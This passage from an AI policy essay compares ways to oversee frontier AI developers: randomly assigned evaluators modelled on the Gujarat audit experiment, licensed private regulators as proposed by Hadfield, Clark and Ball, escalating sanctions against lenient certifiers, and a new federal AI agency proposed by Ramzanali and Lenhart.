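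There may be too few evaluators for random assignment to make much difference. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. An evaluator also has to learn how a developer's systems work, and each additional team with access is another possible source of leaks. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. For AI, an evaluator might serve three years and then have to be replaced. Even with only three or four qualified evaluators, an agency could make the assignments itself, so that developers could no longer choose who evaluates them.

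Honest audits will also achieve little if nobody acts on them. The Gujarat regulator already had a record of cutting off factories' electricity. An AI auditor that reports a serious weakness to an agency with no power over the model can't expect the developer to respond as the factories did.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments decide what results they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government would supervise a few private regulators instead of every AI company.

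Ball credits Hadfield and Clark's paper for his 2025 proposal, but he makes participation voluntary and offers protection from lawsuits over misuse as the incentive to join. He argues that people who distrust monopolies elsewhere should not assume that regulation has to be one. He thinks private bodies would adopt new technology faster than government and that philanthropists would readily pay for them.

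He also thinks developers would trust a neutral private body with commercial secrets that they would hide from an aggressive regulator, and mentions the Frontier Model Forum, which already arranges information sharing. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so it is a better example of cooperation between developers than of neutrality. Philanthropic money is not necessarily neutral either, since some donors to AI safety groups have also invested in developers.

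The main objection to both proposals is that private regulators may compete for customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on government to withdraw licences from regulators that miss their targets, and Ball's proposal includes a similar power. Gujarat's old audit system had both competition and the threat of decertification, yet audits still sold for less than the measurements cost. The comparison is imperfect because Gujarat's auditors only took readings, while Ball's certifiers would also set standards, but if anything that gives his certifiers more ways to be lenient.

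The threat of withdrawing a licence may also be too drastic to be credible. In a chapter called *The Benign Big Gun*, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency whose only real power is to revoke a licence will rarely dare to use it, and that companies know this. They recommend escalating from persuasion and warning letters through fines and prosecution to suspension and, finally, permanent revocation. A commission that supervised AI certifiers could fine one for a careless review, or stop it from taking new clients, long before revoking its licence.

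Random assignment would remove most of certifiers' incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that the two proposals depend on. One compromise is to let certifiers compete for the government's approval instead of the developers'. The commission would assign more developers to certifiers whose past findings had proved more accurate. Certifiers could still try different methods, and developers would have no say in which certifier they got.

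### A new public agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency, partly because they doubt that private regulators would be enough on their own. They cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA, the self-regulator for American stockbrokers, polices brokers adequately, even though a government agency oversees it.

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue more broadly that the government has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technology, most recently when it used export controls to withdraw Anthropic's models. The term echoes "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that make later work harder. They would have the new agency enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect personal data. It would also deal with the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing, search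 engines and data brokers.

This wide remit could make the agency harder to capture. The Australian study found that agencies covering several industries were more willing to prosecute than those covering only one. Cloud providers and their customers want different things, so each would complain if the agency favoured the other. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon operate in several of these markets, and a company would gain more by capturing an agency with power over all of them. Ball's warning about a single point of pressure applies here too.

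The agency's goals could also conflict. An official responsible for safety might welcome an agreement between developers to slow down, while a colleague responsible for competition would want to prohibit it. Neither goal involves promoting the industry, so this conflict is less dangerous than the FAA's former duty to both promote aviation and regulate its safety. Congress could still reduce the conflict by stating which goal comes first.

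The proposal has a clear advantage over the present federal arrangement. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. An agency would normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider objections from rivals and the public, and defend its decision in court. That takes months or years, and developers may release several new models in that time. Congress would therefore also have to give the agency some power to act quickly in an emergency and require it to publish its reasons afterwards.
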